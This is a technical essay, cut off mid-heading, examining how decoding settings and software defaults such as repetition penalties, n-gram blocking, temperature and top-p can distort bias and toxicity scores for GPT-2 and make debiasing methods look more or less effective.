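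The block makes jobs that follow "a" harder to generate than jobs that follow "an". If a test counts "nurse" as stereotypically female and "engineer" as stereotypically male, the block makes the first stereotype less likely and the second more likely, although the rule is the same for prompts about women and men. It also makes "prostitute" less likely, but not "escort". No job is ruled out completely, because GPT-2 can still produce "became a nurse" or "worked as an experienced nurse". Setting n = 2 is much more restrictive because "as a" cannot recur, which also rules out phrases such as "as a child" and "as a result".

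### Group names of different lengths

Under n-gram blocking, the number of tokens in a group's name determines whether GPT-2 can repeat it. With n = 2, GPT-2 can repeat a one-token name any number of times if the neighbouring words change, but it cannot repeat a two-token name. Hugging Face gives the example of an article about New York, which might contain the city's name only once.

Some common bias prompts have this problem, including the 2019 templates about a "Black person" or a "gay person", because two words need at least two tokens. With n = 2, GPT-2 cannot write "Black person" again after "The Black person worked as", but it can write "the woman" again after "The woman worked as", assuming that "woman" is a single token, as very common words usually are.

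The comparison between Black and White people is fair in this respect because both names contain two words, but a comparison between "Black person" and "woman" would not be. GPT-2 would have to replace "Black person" with "he", "the man" or some other description, while it could keep using "woman". Some classifiers' scores depend on the group's name itself, so the scores could differ even if GPT-2 described both groups in the same way.

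Single words can also differ in token count. GPT-2 has whole tokens for common words and splits rarer ones into pieces, so "Christianity" and "Sikhism" may need different numbers of tokens, and so may two first names. If the names chosen for one group are rarer in English web text than those chosen for another, more of them will probably be split, and a block with n = 2 will interfere with them more. A researcher can check how the names are split by running them through the tokenizer.

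The block lets GPT-2 start a split name again but not finish it. Suppose a name consists of the invented pieces "Zel" and "ora" and has already appeared mid-sentence. Greedy decoding does not look ahead, so GPT-2 may write "Zel" again even though the block forbids "ora" after it. GPT-2 would then have to complete the word some other way, and the text would be about someone with a different or misspelt name.

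GPT-2 can mention a two-token name one extra time if the name opens the prompt, because the name's first token has no space before it there and so differs from the token used later. This matters for BOLD, whose prompts can begin with a person's full name. With n = 2 and the prompt "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who", GPT-2 could write "Anthony Tyler" once more but not "Tyler Quinn".

With n = 3, a two-token name can recur, but not twice with the same word before or after it. A three-token name cannot recur, with the same exception for the start of the prompt. Raising n therefore restricts the block to longer names.

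Xu and colleagues object to n-gram blocking because it prevents repeats whether or not they are necessary. Names of people and cities, for example, recur naturally in long documents such as Wikipedia articles. BOLD takes its prompts from Wikipedia, so its continuations should contain many necessary repeats.

### Pronouns, subjects and sentence patterns

A brief search found no experiment that varies n and measures bias or toxicity, so the effects of n-gram blocking on scores have to be inferred from the blocking rule. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), the nearest study, examined how biases grow when a model's outputs feed back into training data. Under beam search, the model's text was less toxic than the data and became even less toxic with feedback. Toxicity was much more stable under top-p sampling. This comparison of decoding methods doesn't estimate the effect of n-gram blocking.

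For pronouns, the difference between n = 2 and n = 3 should be large. A full stop is a token, so with n = 2, once "She" has followed a full stop, GPT-2 cannot put "She" directly after a full stop again. If it would otherwise have begun the next sentence with "She" 50 percent of the time and with "He" 10 percent of the time, the block removes "She" and raises "He" to 20 percent. In a text about a man, the same rule would remove "He" and raise "She".

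A word counter would then find more male words in texts about women and more female words in texts about men. The gap would narrow, although the model's probabilities had not changed. OpenNMT's exemption for full stops would prevent this effect, but Hugging Face's version has no exemption.

With n = 3, GPT-2 can begin many sentences with "She", but it can write "She was" after a full stop only once. The other sentences need a different verb, such as "She had" or "She became". Blocking with n = 3 should change pronoun counts much less than blocking with n = 2, and far less than a strong repetition penalty, which acts on "she" everywhere.

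Like a repetition penalty, n-gram blocking can distort regard scores by shifting the text away from the person being described. If GPT-2 cannot continue with "She was", for example, it may write about her husband or her employer instead.

N-gram blocking also disrupts the parallel clauses GPT-2 often uses to describe people, because no run of n tokens can appear twice. Suppose that, without a block, GPT-2 would continue "The Black person was known for" with "his patience, but he was also known for his temper". With n = 3, it could not write the second "his", because "known for his" already appears where the prompt meets the continuation. The replacement text might be kinder or harsher, so the regard score could change in either direction.

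### Why length and the decoding method matter

Every new token adds another sequence to the forbidden list, so a block has little to act on in a short text. Suppose each earlier token has a 0.5 percent chance of being the same as the current one. With n = 2, the chance that step 2 finds at least one match after t earlier tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ᵗ

which is 7 percent after 15 tokens, 22 percent after 50 and 63 percent after 200. Matches are rarer with n = 3, because two tokens in a row have to agree, but they become more common with length in the same way. A match only makes a difference if GPT-2 was likely to repeat what came next.

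Text length can change a bias score even without n-gram blocking. Blocking adds a second difference between longer and shorter texts, because it will have altered more of the longer ones.

GPT-2 is most likely to repeat itself under greedy decoding and beam search. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) gives GPT-2 these repetition scores, where a lower number means less repetition:

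| Decoding method | Repetition score |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.46 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.36 |
| Top-p | 0.19 |
| Top-k | 0.13 |

N-gram blocking should therefore change more text under the first two methods, so the same value of n alters a greedy run more than a top-k run.

Under greedy decoding, a researcher can find out exactly which texts n-gram blocking will change by first generating them without it. Blocking takes effect only when GPT-2's top choice would complete a repeated n-gram, so the texts it changes are those that otherwise contain a repeat, counting the prompt. The researcher can then count these texts for each group. If 60 percent of the texts about one group contain a repeat and 30 percent of those about another do, blocking will change twice the share of texts about the first.

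The effect of blocking is harder to predict with beam search, because a block can also change the words before the forbidden one. Hugging Face notes that its beam search does not rescale the probabilities after such rules unless the user asks for it. Suppose a candidate text has reached a second "worked as", where "a" had a probability of 0.80 and "an" 0.10. With sampling, blocking "a" raises "an" to 0.50. Beam search scores the candidate with the original 0.10, so it ranks lower against candidates that don't repeat "worked as". The search may drop it and return a text without a second job.

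## Defaults and software that change the settings unnoticed

Researchers can run GPT-2 without choosing any of the settings described so far. If their code omits a value, the software fills one in, and they may then report only that they used "default settings". That phrase can mean greedy decoding or sampling, a temperature of 1 or 0.7, and a limit of 20 tokens or 256, depending on which function they called and which version of the software they had.

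### One library, three sets of defaults

Hugging Face's Transformers library offers three common ways to generate text with GPT-2. The most direct is the generate function. According to Hugging Face's current guide, *Text generation*, the function decodes greedily and stops after 20 tokens unless the model's configuration gives other values.

An older version of Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* says that the 20 tokens include the prompt. Such a limit can give different groups different amounts of new text. If each word is one token, "The woman was known for" leaves room for 15 new tokens and "The Black person was known for" for 14. BOLD's prompts differ by up to three words, so the effect there could be larger.

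Needham (2023), on *Hugging Face*, set no length limit, but the default one still applied. The model named Theresa May as the British prime minister, began to repeat itself and was cut off at "Theresa May is the". A warning said that version 5 would remove this default from the configuration, but the current guide still lists it as 20.

Most bias researchers want many different texts per prompt, so they turn sampling on. Hugging Face's *Generation* lists the version 5 defaults that apply to sampling when the model sets no values of its own: a temperature of 1, top-p at 1 and top-k at 50. The first two have no effect, but the third limits GPT-2 to about 0.1 percent of its vocabulary at each step. Sampling at a temperature of 1 therefore uses the model's own probabilities unchanged only if top-k is also turned off, which researchers may not realize.

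The second way is the text-generation pipeline, a wrapper that takes a prompt and returns text. For this task, GPT-2's configuration file turns sampling on and limits the prompt and output together to 50 tokens. Recent versions of the pipeline also default to a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 256 new tokens. The third way is an example script that Hugging Face distributes with the library.

| Way of running GPT-2 | Sampling | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Length limit |
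|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate function | Off | Not used | Not used | Not used | 20 tokens |
| Generate function, sampling turned on | On | 1 | 50 | Off | 20 tokens |
| Pipeline, around 2022 | On | 1 | 50 | Off | 50 tokens with the prompt |
| Pipeline, recent versions | On | 0.7 | 50 | Off | 256 new tokens |
| Example script, version 4.12.3 | On | 1 | Off | 0.9 | 20 new tokens |

Two of the main studies of decoding and bias use "default" for different settings. Dhamala and colleagues give p = 0.9 as the library's default and cite the example script, but the generate function leaves top-p off by default. Akyürek and colleagues used the pipeline's defaults unless they said otherwise. In 2022 those defaults should have been top-k at 50 and no top-p.

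The defaults p = 0.9 for top-p sampling and k = 50 for top-k sampling can allow different numbers of words. After "Donald", p = 0.9 allows the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to generate only "Trump", while k = 50 allows 50 words. After "The", k = 50 still allows 50 words, but p = 0.9 may allow thousands.

Researchers who chose their own decoding settings don't agree on them either. Dhamala and colleagues list ten papers on bias in generated text. Three give no settings, and the other seven use five different combinations.

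### When the default changes

Kirk and colleagues kept GPT-2's defaults in 2021 to see what a non-expert would get. With the same weights, the pipeline's defaults today give a lower temperature and roughly five times as much text as they did then. In the invented example with groups A and B, the same drop in temperature reversed the gap.

Researchers who set a maximum length may still get longer texts. In *Setting max_length does not limit length of output*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user set the pipeline's limit to 50 tokens. The default of 256 new tokens overrode that limit, and all three generated texts ran far past it. The program printed a warning but did not stop. On GPT-2's page, adover134 reported that the same setting did not behave as documented.

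A paper could therefore report a limit of 50 tokens for texts that were several times longer. Akyürek and colleagues found that length changes the toxicity ratio on BOLD, but they tested nothing longer than 50 tokens, so their results can't be used to correct for a run at 256 tokens.

### The order of the steps

Researchers who combine several settings also depend on the order in which the software applies them. Hugging Face's list of parameters does not give the order, but the code does. With sampling on, the generate function works as follows:

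1. The repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens already in the text.
2. N-gram blocking sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity.
3. Temperature divides the logits.
4. Top-k removes all but the k most likely tokens.
5. Top-p removes further tokens from those that remain.
6. The program turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token.

(Beam search applies the repetition penalty to log-probabilities instead of raw logits.)

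Other programs use a different order. For example, llama.cpp applies top-k and top-p first and temperature last by default. Suppose that after a prompt about a woman, a model gives four words the probabilities in the second column below, and the researcher sets the temperature to 0.5 and p to 0.9.

| Word | Original probability | Temperature first | Top-p first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 50% | 73.5% | 69.0% |
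| "teacher" | 30% | 26.5% | 24.8% |
| "prostitute" | 15% | 0% | 6.2% |
| "lawyer" | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose GPT-2 gives "nurse", "teacher", a demeaning word and a fourth word probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the test uses a temperature of 0.5 and top-p with p = 0.9. If the program applies temperature first, it squares the probabilities to 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. The first two words then make up 93 percent of the total, so top-p keeps only those. If the program applies top-p first, "nurse" and "teacher" make up only 80 percent, so it also keeps the demeaning word to reach 90. That word then appears in about one text in 16, whereas it never appears when temperature comes first, although both runs would report the same temperature and the same p.

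Above a temperature of 1, the effect reverses. At a temperature of 2, applying temperature first spreads the probabilities so widely that top-p keeps all four words, while applying top-p first still keeps three.

The order of n-gram blocking and truncation matters even more. Suppose a block with n = 2 forbids a second "Donald Trump". In Hugging Face's order, the block removes "Trump", and top-p then chooses among the remaining words. In the reverse order, top-p at 0.95 would keep only "Trump" and the block would then remove it, leaving no word to sample.

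The multiplicative repetition penalty and temperature give the same result in either order, because both only rescale a logit and neither changes its sign. But a lower temperature makes the penalty stronger. For a repeated token with a logit of 12, θ = 1.2 divides the odds by about 7 at a temperature of 1 and by about 17 at 0.7. Anyone who moves to the newer pipeline and keeps θ = 1.2 therefore also gets a stronger penalty.

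### A penalty nobody asked for

Some programs penalise repetition unless the user turns the penalty off. Hollows found the same multiplicative penalty in twelve programs besides vLLM, llama.cpp and Hugging Face's. One of them, Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers, sets the penalty to 1.1 by default.

Ollama is newer than the main studies of GPT-2's bias, so it can't have affected them. It could affect an attempt to repeat them, since even a repetition penalty of θ = 1.1 is severe for the smallest GPT-2.

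The penalty also covers different lengths of text in different software. Hugging Face's version covers the whole text, while llama.cpp's covers only the last 64 tokens by default. The two cover the same words in a text of 50 tokens, but in a text of 256, llama.cpp stops penalising the group's name from the prompt once it is more than 64 tokens back, unless the name has come up again. Hollows also found a bug in llama.cpp. Setting this length to −1 turned the penalty off, although according to the documentation it extends the penalty to the model's whole context.

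Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the penalty, because the penalty changes the logits before greedy decoding picks the highest one. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured the consequences by running five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with greedy decoding in Hugging Face's library and five other programs, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same.

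The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 78.5 percent in Hugging Face's library and 61.9 percent in Ollama. Setting Ollama's penalty to 1.0 raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama had also inserted an extra token at the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the extra token mattered much more than the penalty (8.3 points against 1.7), and neither change affected Qwen3 4B.

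A model that reasons at length has to repeat the same numbers and symbols, which may explain why the penalty hurt the DeepSeek model most. On a science test, Ollama's outputs for that model were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average than those from Hugging Face's library.

Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues matched the defaults. Programs round numbers differently and process prompts in different-sized pieces, and a tiny change in a logit can alter which of two nearly equal tokens ranks first. One such change moved the DeepSeek model's score on the science test by 3.5 points, or seven of 198 questions. These effects had no consistent direction.

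None of the four main benchmarks measures social bias. In a smaller test, the share of harmful requests that got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs.

Readers often can't find out which program a study used. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36 percent named the program.

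### How much of a score comes from the software

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) included bias tests in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B in five frameworks: Hugging Face's generate function, its pipeline, LangChain (a wrapper around that pipeline), vLLM and Ollama. The models are about the size of the largest GPT-2 but, unlike GPT-2, were trained to follow instructions.

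Two of the six benchmarks, BBQ and StereoSet, test for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions. The other four, MMLU, TriviaQA and two versions of TruthfulQA, test factual knowledge. Masoudian and colleagues ran everything in four modes and calculated how much the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between frameworks for the same model and benchmark.

| Mode | Settings that all frameworks share | Average variance between frameworks |
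|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Greedy decoding, 256 new tokens | 0.00074 |
| Fix | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.9, top-k 50, repetition penalty 1.1, 256 new tokens | 0.00112 |
| Token=256 | 256 new tokens only | 0.00118 |
| Default | None | 0.00190 |

The first variance is 39 percent of the last. Masoudian and colleagues attribute that 39 percent to the frameworks themselves and the remaining 61 percent to sampling noise and differing defaults. They add that the split is approximate because a framework's effect may depend on the settings.

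The two middle rows suggest that most of the increase in variance from defaults in this study came from text length. When each framework used its own temperature, truncation and penalty, the variance rose only from 0.00112 to 0.00118. When each also used its own length limit, it rose to 0.00190.

The 39 percent may also depend heavily on a few combinations of model and benchmark. The paper prints standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.026, which are lower than the square roots of the first and last variances, 0.027 and 0.044. This would happen if the paper averaged a separate standard deviation for each combination and a few combinations varied much more than the rest.

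Masoudian and colleagues list these defaults:

| Framework | Model | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Llama, Qwen | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | No limit |
| Ollama | Gemma | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 1.1 | No limit |
| vLLM | All three | 1.0 | Off | Off | Off | 16 |
| Hugging Face and LangChain | Llama | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | Off | 20 |
| Hugging Face and LangChain | Gemma | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | Off | 20 |
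| Hugging Face and LangChain | Qwen | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 1.1 | 20 |

Qwen's developers put a repetition penalty of 1.1 in the model's configuration. Hugging Face's library applied it, but the tested version of vLLM ignored the configuration. A comparison of Llama and Qwen at Hugging Face's defaults would penalise repetition in Qwen but not in Llama.

The entry for the pipeline may be wrong. If the pipeline and the generate function shared all their defaults, their results should differ only by chance. They differed significantly in 2 of 33 comparisons when the settings were fixed, but in 19 when the defaults were used. The pipeline's limit of 256 new tokens could explain part of this. But 17 differences remained when both had that limit, so some other default must have differed. The pipeline's temperature of 0.7 is a candidate.

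Bias scores usually changed less than factual scores. At default settings, the average difference from the generate function was:

| Model | Factual benchmarks | Bias benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Gemma | 4.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Qwen | 4.7 points | 0.4 points |

Across the three models and four modes, factual scores changed more than bias scores in 9 of 12 cases. Llama under greedy decoding was an exception, with bias scores changing by 3.7 points and factual scores by 1.2.

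This is only partly reassuring for GPT-2 studies. In both bias benchmarks the model picks an option, and any text after its choice isn't scored, whereas a regard or toxicity classifier scores the whole continuation. The average can also stay steady while many individual answers change. In one setup, Llama's StereoSet results differed from its results with the generate function on 48 percent of items.

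### Models that fix the temperature

GPT-2 runs on a researcher's own computer, so the researcher can in principle control every setting. Companies that host newer models may not allow this. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) note in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 series accept only a temperature of 1.

Because GPT-5's temperature is fixed at 1, a comparison that runs from GPT-2 to GPT-5, like the one by Wyer and colleagues, can match temperatures only by running every model at 1. A study that keeps GPT-2 at 0.7 can't lower GPT-5's temperature to match.

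A fixed temperature can also affect the results when a language model does the scoring. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models for bias in decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, all at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether each model's stated reasoning mentioned the attribute under test, such as gender or religion. The judge had to run at temperature 1, so it could give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next.

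## How unmatched settings can imitate debiasing

Researchers usually test a debiasing method by comparing GPT-2's output with and without it. If the decoding settings differ between the two runs, the settings alone can shrink the gap between groups and make the method look more effective than it is. Several debiasing papers on GPT-2 match their settings carefully, but at least one comparison between methods is confounded by a repetition penalty. Even identical settings can affect GPT-2's output differently once a method has changed the model's probabilities.

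### A 56 percent reduction with no debiasing

Dhamala and colleagues give figures for the smallest GPT-2 that show how large the effect can be. They tested temperatures from 0.4 to 0.9, and raising the temperature changed the share of texts with negative regard as follows:

| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about women | 15.6% | 28.1% | +12.5 points |
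| Texts about men | 26.6% | 32.9% | +6.3 points |
| Gap | 11.0 points | 4.8 points | −6.2 points |

Suppose a researcher runs ordinary GPT-2 at the lower temperature and a "debiased" GPT-2 at the higher one, and the debiasing method has no effect. The researcher would report a 56 percent reduction in the gender gap, even though the text had become more negative about both women and men.

Splitting the change as before, into the effect of the method at the higher temperature and the effect of the settings on the untreated model, gives

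4.8 − 11.0 = [4.8 − 4.8] + [4.8 − 11.0] = 0 − 6.2

A mismatch can also make a harmful method look moderately successful. If the method widened the gap by 3 points at the higher temperature, the treated model would score 7.8, which is still 29 percent below the untreated model's 11.0.

Swapping the temperatures can make a good method look useless. If a method halved the gap at the lower temperature, to 5.5 points, a researcher who had run the baseline at the higher temperature would compare that with the baseline's 4.8 points and conclude that bias had grown.

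That second mismatch does make a method look better if the paper reports how often the text is negative rather than the gap between groups. Going from the higher temperature to the lower one cuts negative regard by 44 percent for women and 19 percent for men. Either mismatch can therefore look like debiasing, depending on which score the paper reports.

The 6.2-point figure is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points either way if each percentage comes from 1,000 texts (ten templates with 100 texts each). But the average gap across gender, race, religion and sexual orientation also fell as temperature, p and k rose.

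The split above credits the method with whatever it does at the new settings. A researcher could equally measure its effect at the old ones. With d₁ for the lower temperature and d₂ for the higher one,

B(new, d₂) − B(old, d₁) = [B(new, d₁) − B(old, d₁)] + [B(new, d₂) − B(new, d₁)]

The two versions can give different results. For example, if a method removed one hostile stock phrase about men that GPT-2 used only at low temperature, it might cut the gap from 11.0 to 5.0 points at the lower temperature but leave it at 4.8 at the higher one. The first split would attribute none of the 6.2-point reduction to the method, while the second would attribute 6.0 points to it. Both are correct because the method works only at the lower temperature.

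### What bias papers report

Dhamala and colleagues warn that comparing debiasing results from different decoding set-ups can mislead. Akyürek and colleagues likewise write that unjustified choices of decoding settings may lead to "dramatically different bias conclusions". Readers can check for the problem only if papers state their settings. The ten papers that Dhamala and colleagues surveyed give these:

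| Settings | Papers |
|---|---|
| None given | 3 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 3 |
| Top-k at 40, temperature 0.7 | 2 (one also used top-p at 0.95) |
| Top-k at 40 and top-p at 0.95 | 1 |
| Temperature 1 | 1 |

The three papers that don't report their settings include Sheng and colleagues' 2019 paper and a paper on a method for reducing political bias. The researchers may have used the same settings throughout and not thought it worth mentioning, so the omission doesn't show that the settings differed.

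The survey also can't show whether the treated and untreated models in a paper used the same settings, because it lists settings by paper, not by model. It omits repetition penalties, n-gram blocking and text length. A paper listed with "top-p 0.9" could have applied a repetition penalty to only one of the models it compared.

### The settings in GPT-2 debiasing studies

Many debiasing methods for GPT-2 leave its weights unchanged and adjust the next-token probabilities during generation. In *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), a smaller GPT-2 estimates how likely each possible next token is to keep the text in a desired class, such as non-toxic. GeDi then multiplies the main model's probabilities by a power of those estimates.

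Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, and added the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

z′ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z⁺ comes from the expert, z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength.

*Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) describes a debiasing method that needs no extra model. It runs GPT-2 a second time with an added instruction that encourages, for example, hateful text, then lowers the probability of the words the instruction made more likely. *Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (Kumar, Ma and Zeligson, 2023) repeats this method and extends it to insults and political bias.

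Two later papers adapted these ideas. *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Tong, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) used expert models trained on stereotypes and their opposites. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) used further training on non-toxic text and also made words less likely if a model trained on toxic text favoured them.

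The papers describe these settings:

| Study | GPT-2 model | Untreated | Treated | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Greedy, θ = 1.2 | Same | Yes |
| Schick and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Beam width 3, 20 tokens | Same | Yes |
| Kumar, Ma and Zeligson | 1.5 billion | Beam width 3, 20 tokens | Same | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, DExperts | 774 million | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1, 20 tokens | Same | Yes |
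| Liu and colleagues, GeDi | 774 million | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1, 20 tokens | Same, plus θ = 1.2 | No |
| Tong and colleagues | 355 million | Top-p 0.9, temperature 1, 15 tokens | Same | Yes |
| Park and Rudzicz | 124 million | 20 tokens, nothing else given | 20 tokens, nothing else given | Unclear |

Krause and colleagues note that GeDi makes the probabilities more sharply peaked, which tends to improve quality and reduce diversity. To make the comparison fair, they used greedy decoding and the same repetition penalty for every model, including the main competing method, PPLM ("plug and play language model"), which uses a classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal activity at each step. On a scale from 1 to 3, people rated the toxicity of ordinary GPT-2's text at 1.45, and that of two versions of GeDi at 1.17 and 1.13. A difference in stated settings can't explain the lower ratings.

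Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. At its strongest setting, it cut the share of toxic continuations from 61.1 to 29.5 percent, according to the toxicity classifier Perspective API. Human raters saw a similar fall on a sample of 100 prompts, from 39.0 to 19.7 percent. Kumar, Ma and Zeligson found that the average toxicity score fell by 43 percent, but insults fell by only 27 percent and political bias by 21 percent.

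**DExperts.** The main comparison, between DExperts and ordinary GPT-2, uses the same stated settings, and PPLM ran without a penalty too. Only GeDi had one, because Liu and colleagues gave it the settings its developers recommended. That is a reasonable way to treat a rival method, and they list the penalty openly in their appendix. (Dhamala and colleagues' introduction wrongly includes DExperts among papers that omit decoding details, though their own survey table gives its top-p value.)

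Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. These are some of their results:

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Distinct words | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

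Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger GPT-2, so a lower figure suggests more fluent text. The diversity figures are the number of distinct words or sequences relative to the text's length.

The penalty could account for part of GeDi's high perplexity, because it pushes the model away from words it would otherwise repeat. It would also explain why GeDi has the most distinct words. It could raise or lower toxicity. The penalty was probably mild, since the listed settings include a "scale" of 10 that matches a safeguard in the original GeDi. It seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 21.7 and 12.8 percent, but the published results include no run of GeDi without the penalty.

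Tong and colleagues call their settings the defaults of Hugging Face's library, but the values match its example script, not its generate function. On BOLD's gender prompts, the regard gap of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 fell by half a point, from 1.97 to 1.47, on a scale where 100 is the maximum. In Dhamala and colleagues' example, changing temperature alone moved a gap in regard by 6.2 points. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, but a modest mismatch in settings could easily produce or erase a half-point improvement.

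The result is also fragile at matched settings. On the smallest GPT-2, the same method raised the gap from 0.56 to 1.20, and each figure comes from a single run. Tong and colleagues have firmer evidence from StereoSet, where the share of stereotyped choices for race fell from 61.4 to 50.1 percent (50 means no preference). StereoSet needs no generated text, so top-p and text length can't have caused that drop.

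Park and Rudzicz report toxicity on BOLD for several groups but don't give a decoding method, temperature or penalty, so a reader can't tell whether the runs used the same settings. Their percentages also suggest very small counts. Before debiasing, the rates for African, European, Hispanic and Asian Americans are 5.83, 5.83, 2.91 and 1.94 percent, which is what 6, 6, 3 and 2 toxic texts out of 103 would give. After debiasing, the rates correspond to 0, 3, 2 and 0 texts. With so few toxic texts, chance could change the gaps between groups even if every setting matched.

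Comparing figures across papers is even riskier. Park and Rudzicz used the same 1,225 provocative prompts, classifier and maximum length as Schick and colleagues. Untreated GPT-2 produced toxic text for 38.9 percent of the prompts in their study and 61.1 percent in the earlier one. Comparing these baselines would show a 36 percent reduction with no debiasing. The two studies used different sizes of GPT-2 and may also have used different decoding settings.

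The word "default" can also be ambiguous. *ROBBIE* (2023), a comparison of bias tests and debiasing methods, applies self-debiasing with Schick and colleagues' default parameters for the scaling function. Those parameters control how strongly the method lowers a word's probability, but they do not set the temperature, beam width or text length.

Some newer work avoids the issue by not generating text. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) altered the weights of BERT and similar models to reduce gender bias, and scored them on the probabilities of words in fixed sentences, which decoding settings don't affect.

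### Methods that act like a change of temperature

Using the same decoding settings for both models removes the confound caused by different settings. Those settings may still affect the two models differently, because a debiasing method may reshape the probabilities much as a change of temperature would.

DExperts shows how this can happen. In one version, Liu and colleagues kept the anti-expert but used the main model itself as the expert, so the formula became

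z′ = (1 + α)z − αz⁻

Suppose the anti-expert has the same preferences among harmless words as the main model, but weaker, so that z⁻ = 0.8z. With α = 2, the value they used, the new logits are 3z − 1.6z = 1.4z. Multiplying every logit by 1.4 is the same as setting the temperature to 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The researcher would report a temperature of 1 for both models, but the treated model would sample harmless words as if its temperature were 0.71. If the anti-expert's preferences were stronger than the main model's, with z⁻ = 1.2z, the effective temperature would be about 1.67.

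The results partly support such sharpening. With only the anti-expert, the diversity of three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73, as it would at a lower temperature. But perplexity doubled, and a lower temperature should reduce it, so sharpening can't fully explain the results. Liu and colleagues attribute them to a weaker contrast between the main model and the anti-expert. The full version of DExperts kept almost all of GPT-2's diversity, so its lower toxicity probably doesn't come from sharpening.

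Lost diversity matters here because of how Liu and colleagues count toxicity. They ask whether at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation has an independent 3 percent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁵ ≈ 53%

If all 25 continuations were identical, the chance would be 3 percent. A method that made the continuations more alike would therefore improve this score without making the average continuation less toxic.

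GeDi's sharpening comes partly from raising its estimates to the power of 30. If two harmless words have estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.8 of keeping the text in the desired class, the method multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by (0.9/0.8)³⁰, or about 34. Krause and colleagues attribute the sharper peaks to a later step, which removes words with low estimates.

Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding, which avoids most of this problem because sharpening that keeps the ranking of words doesn't change which word is chosen. The repetition penalty weakens that protection because its effect depends on the gaps between logits. They first adjusted the logits so that the highest was always 10, so a penalty of θ = 1.2 lowers the logit of a repeated top word by 1.67. If that word leads a new word by 1, the model chooses the new word instead. If a debiasing method doubles all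 the differences between logits, the lead becomes 2 and the repeated word stays on top. The treated model would then repeat itself more than the untreated one under the same penalty.

Self-debiasing can flatten the probabilities instead. For each word w, it compares the ordinary probability with the one under the harmful instruction:

Δ(w) = p(w) − p(w with the instruction)

If Δ is negative, the method multiplies the word's probability by exp(λΔ), but never by less than 0.01. Then it rescales all the probabilities. Schick and colleagues point out that two words with Δ at or above zero keep their relative odds, which a change of temperature would alter.

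The difference Δ is absolute, though, so the method acts most strongly on words that are already likely. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of "was" from 0.60 to 0.65 and that of an insult from 0.001 to 0.01, and λ = 100. The factor for "was" would be exp(−5), or about 0.007, so the method uses its minimum of 0.01 instead. The factor for the insult is exp(−0.9), or about 0.41. If no other word loses weight, the probability of "was" falls from 60 percent to about 1.5 percent. The insult loses much less of its weight, although the instruction made it ten times as likely.

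Where GPT-2 gives a harmless word high probability, self-debiasing could spread some of that probability over other words, as a high temperature does. Consistent with this, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 21.4 at λ = 100. But human raters found the debiased text slightly more fluent than the original, so any such spreading did little visible damage under beam search.

### The same setting at a different step

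Settings with the same value can also differ in where the program applies them. With ordinary GPT-2, top-p at 0.9 removes the model's own unlikely words. DExperts removes the main model's unlikely words before adding the experts' logits, then samples from all the remaining words. Liu and colleagues do this on purpose, so that the experts can't bring back a word to which the main model gives a low probability.

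Suppose GPT-2 gives four words probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the experts multiply the weight of the last one, a kind word, by 20. If top-p filtering with p = 0.9 comes before this adjustment, it removes the kind word and the experts can't restore it. If the same filtering comes afterwards, the kind word has a weight of 1.0 out of a total of 1.95 and is the most likely choice.

### The same θ after a shift in the logits

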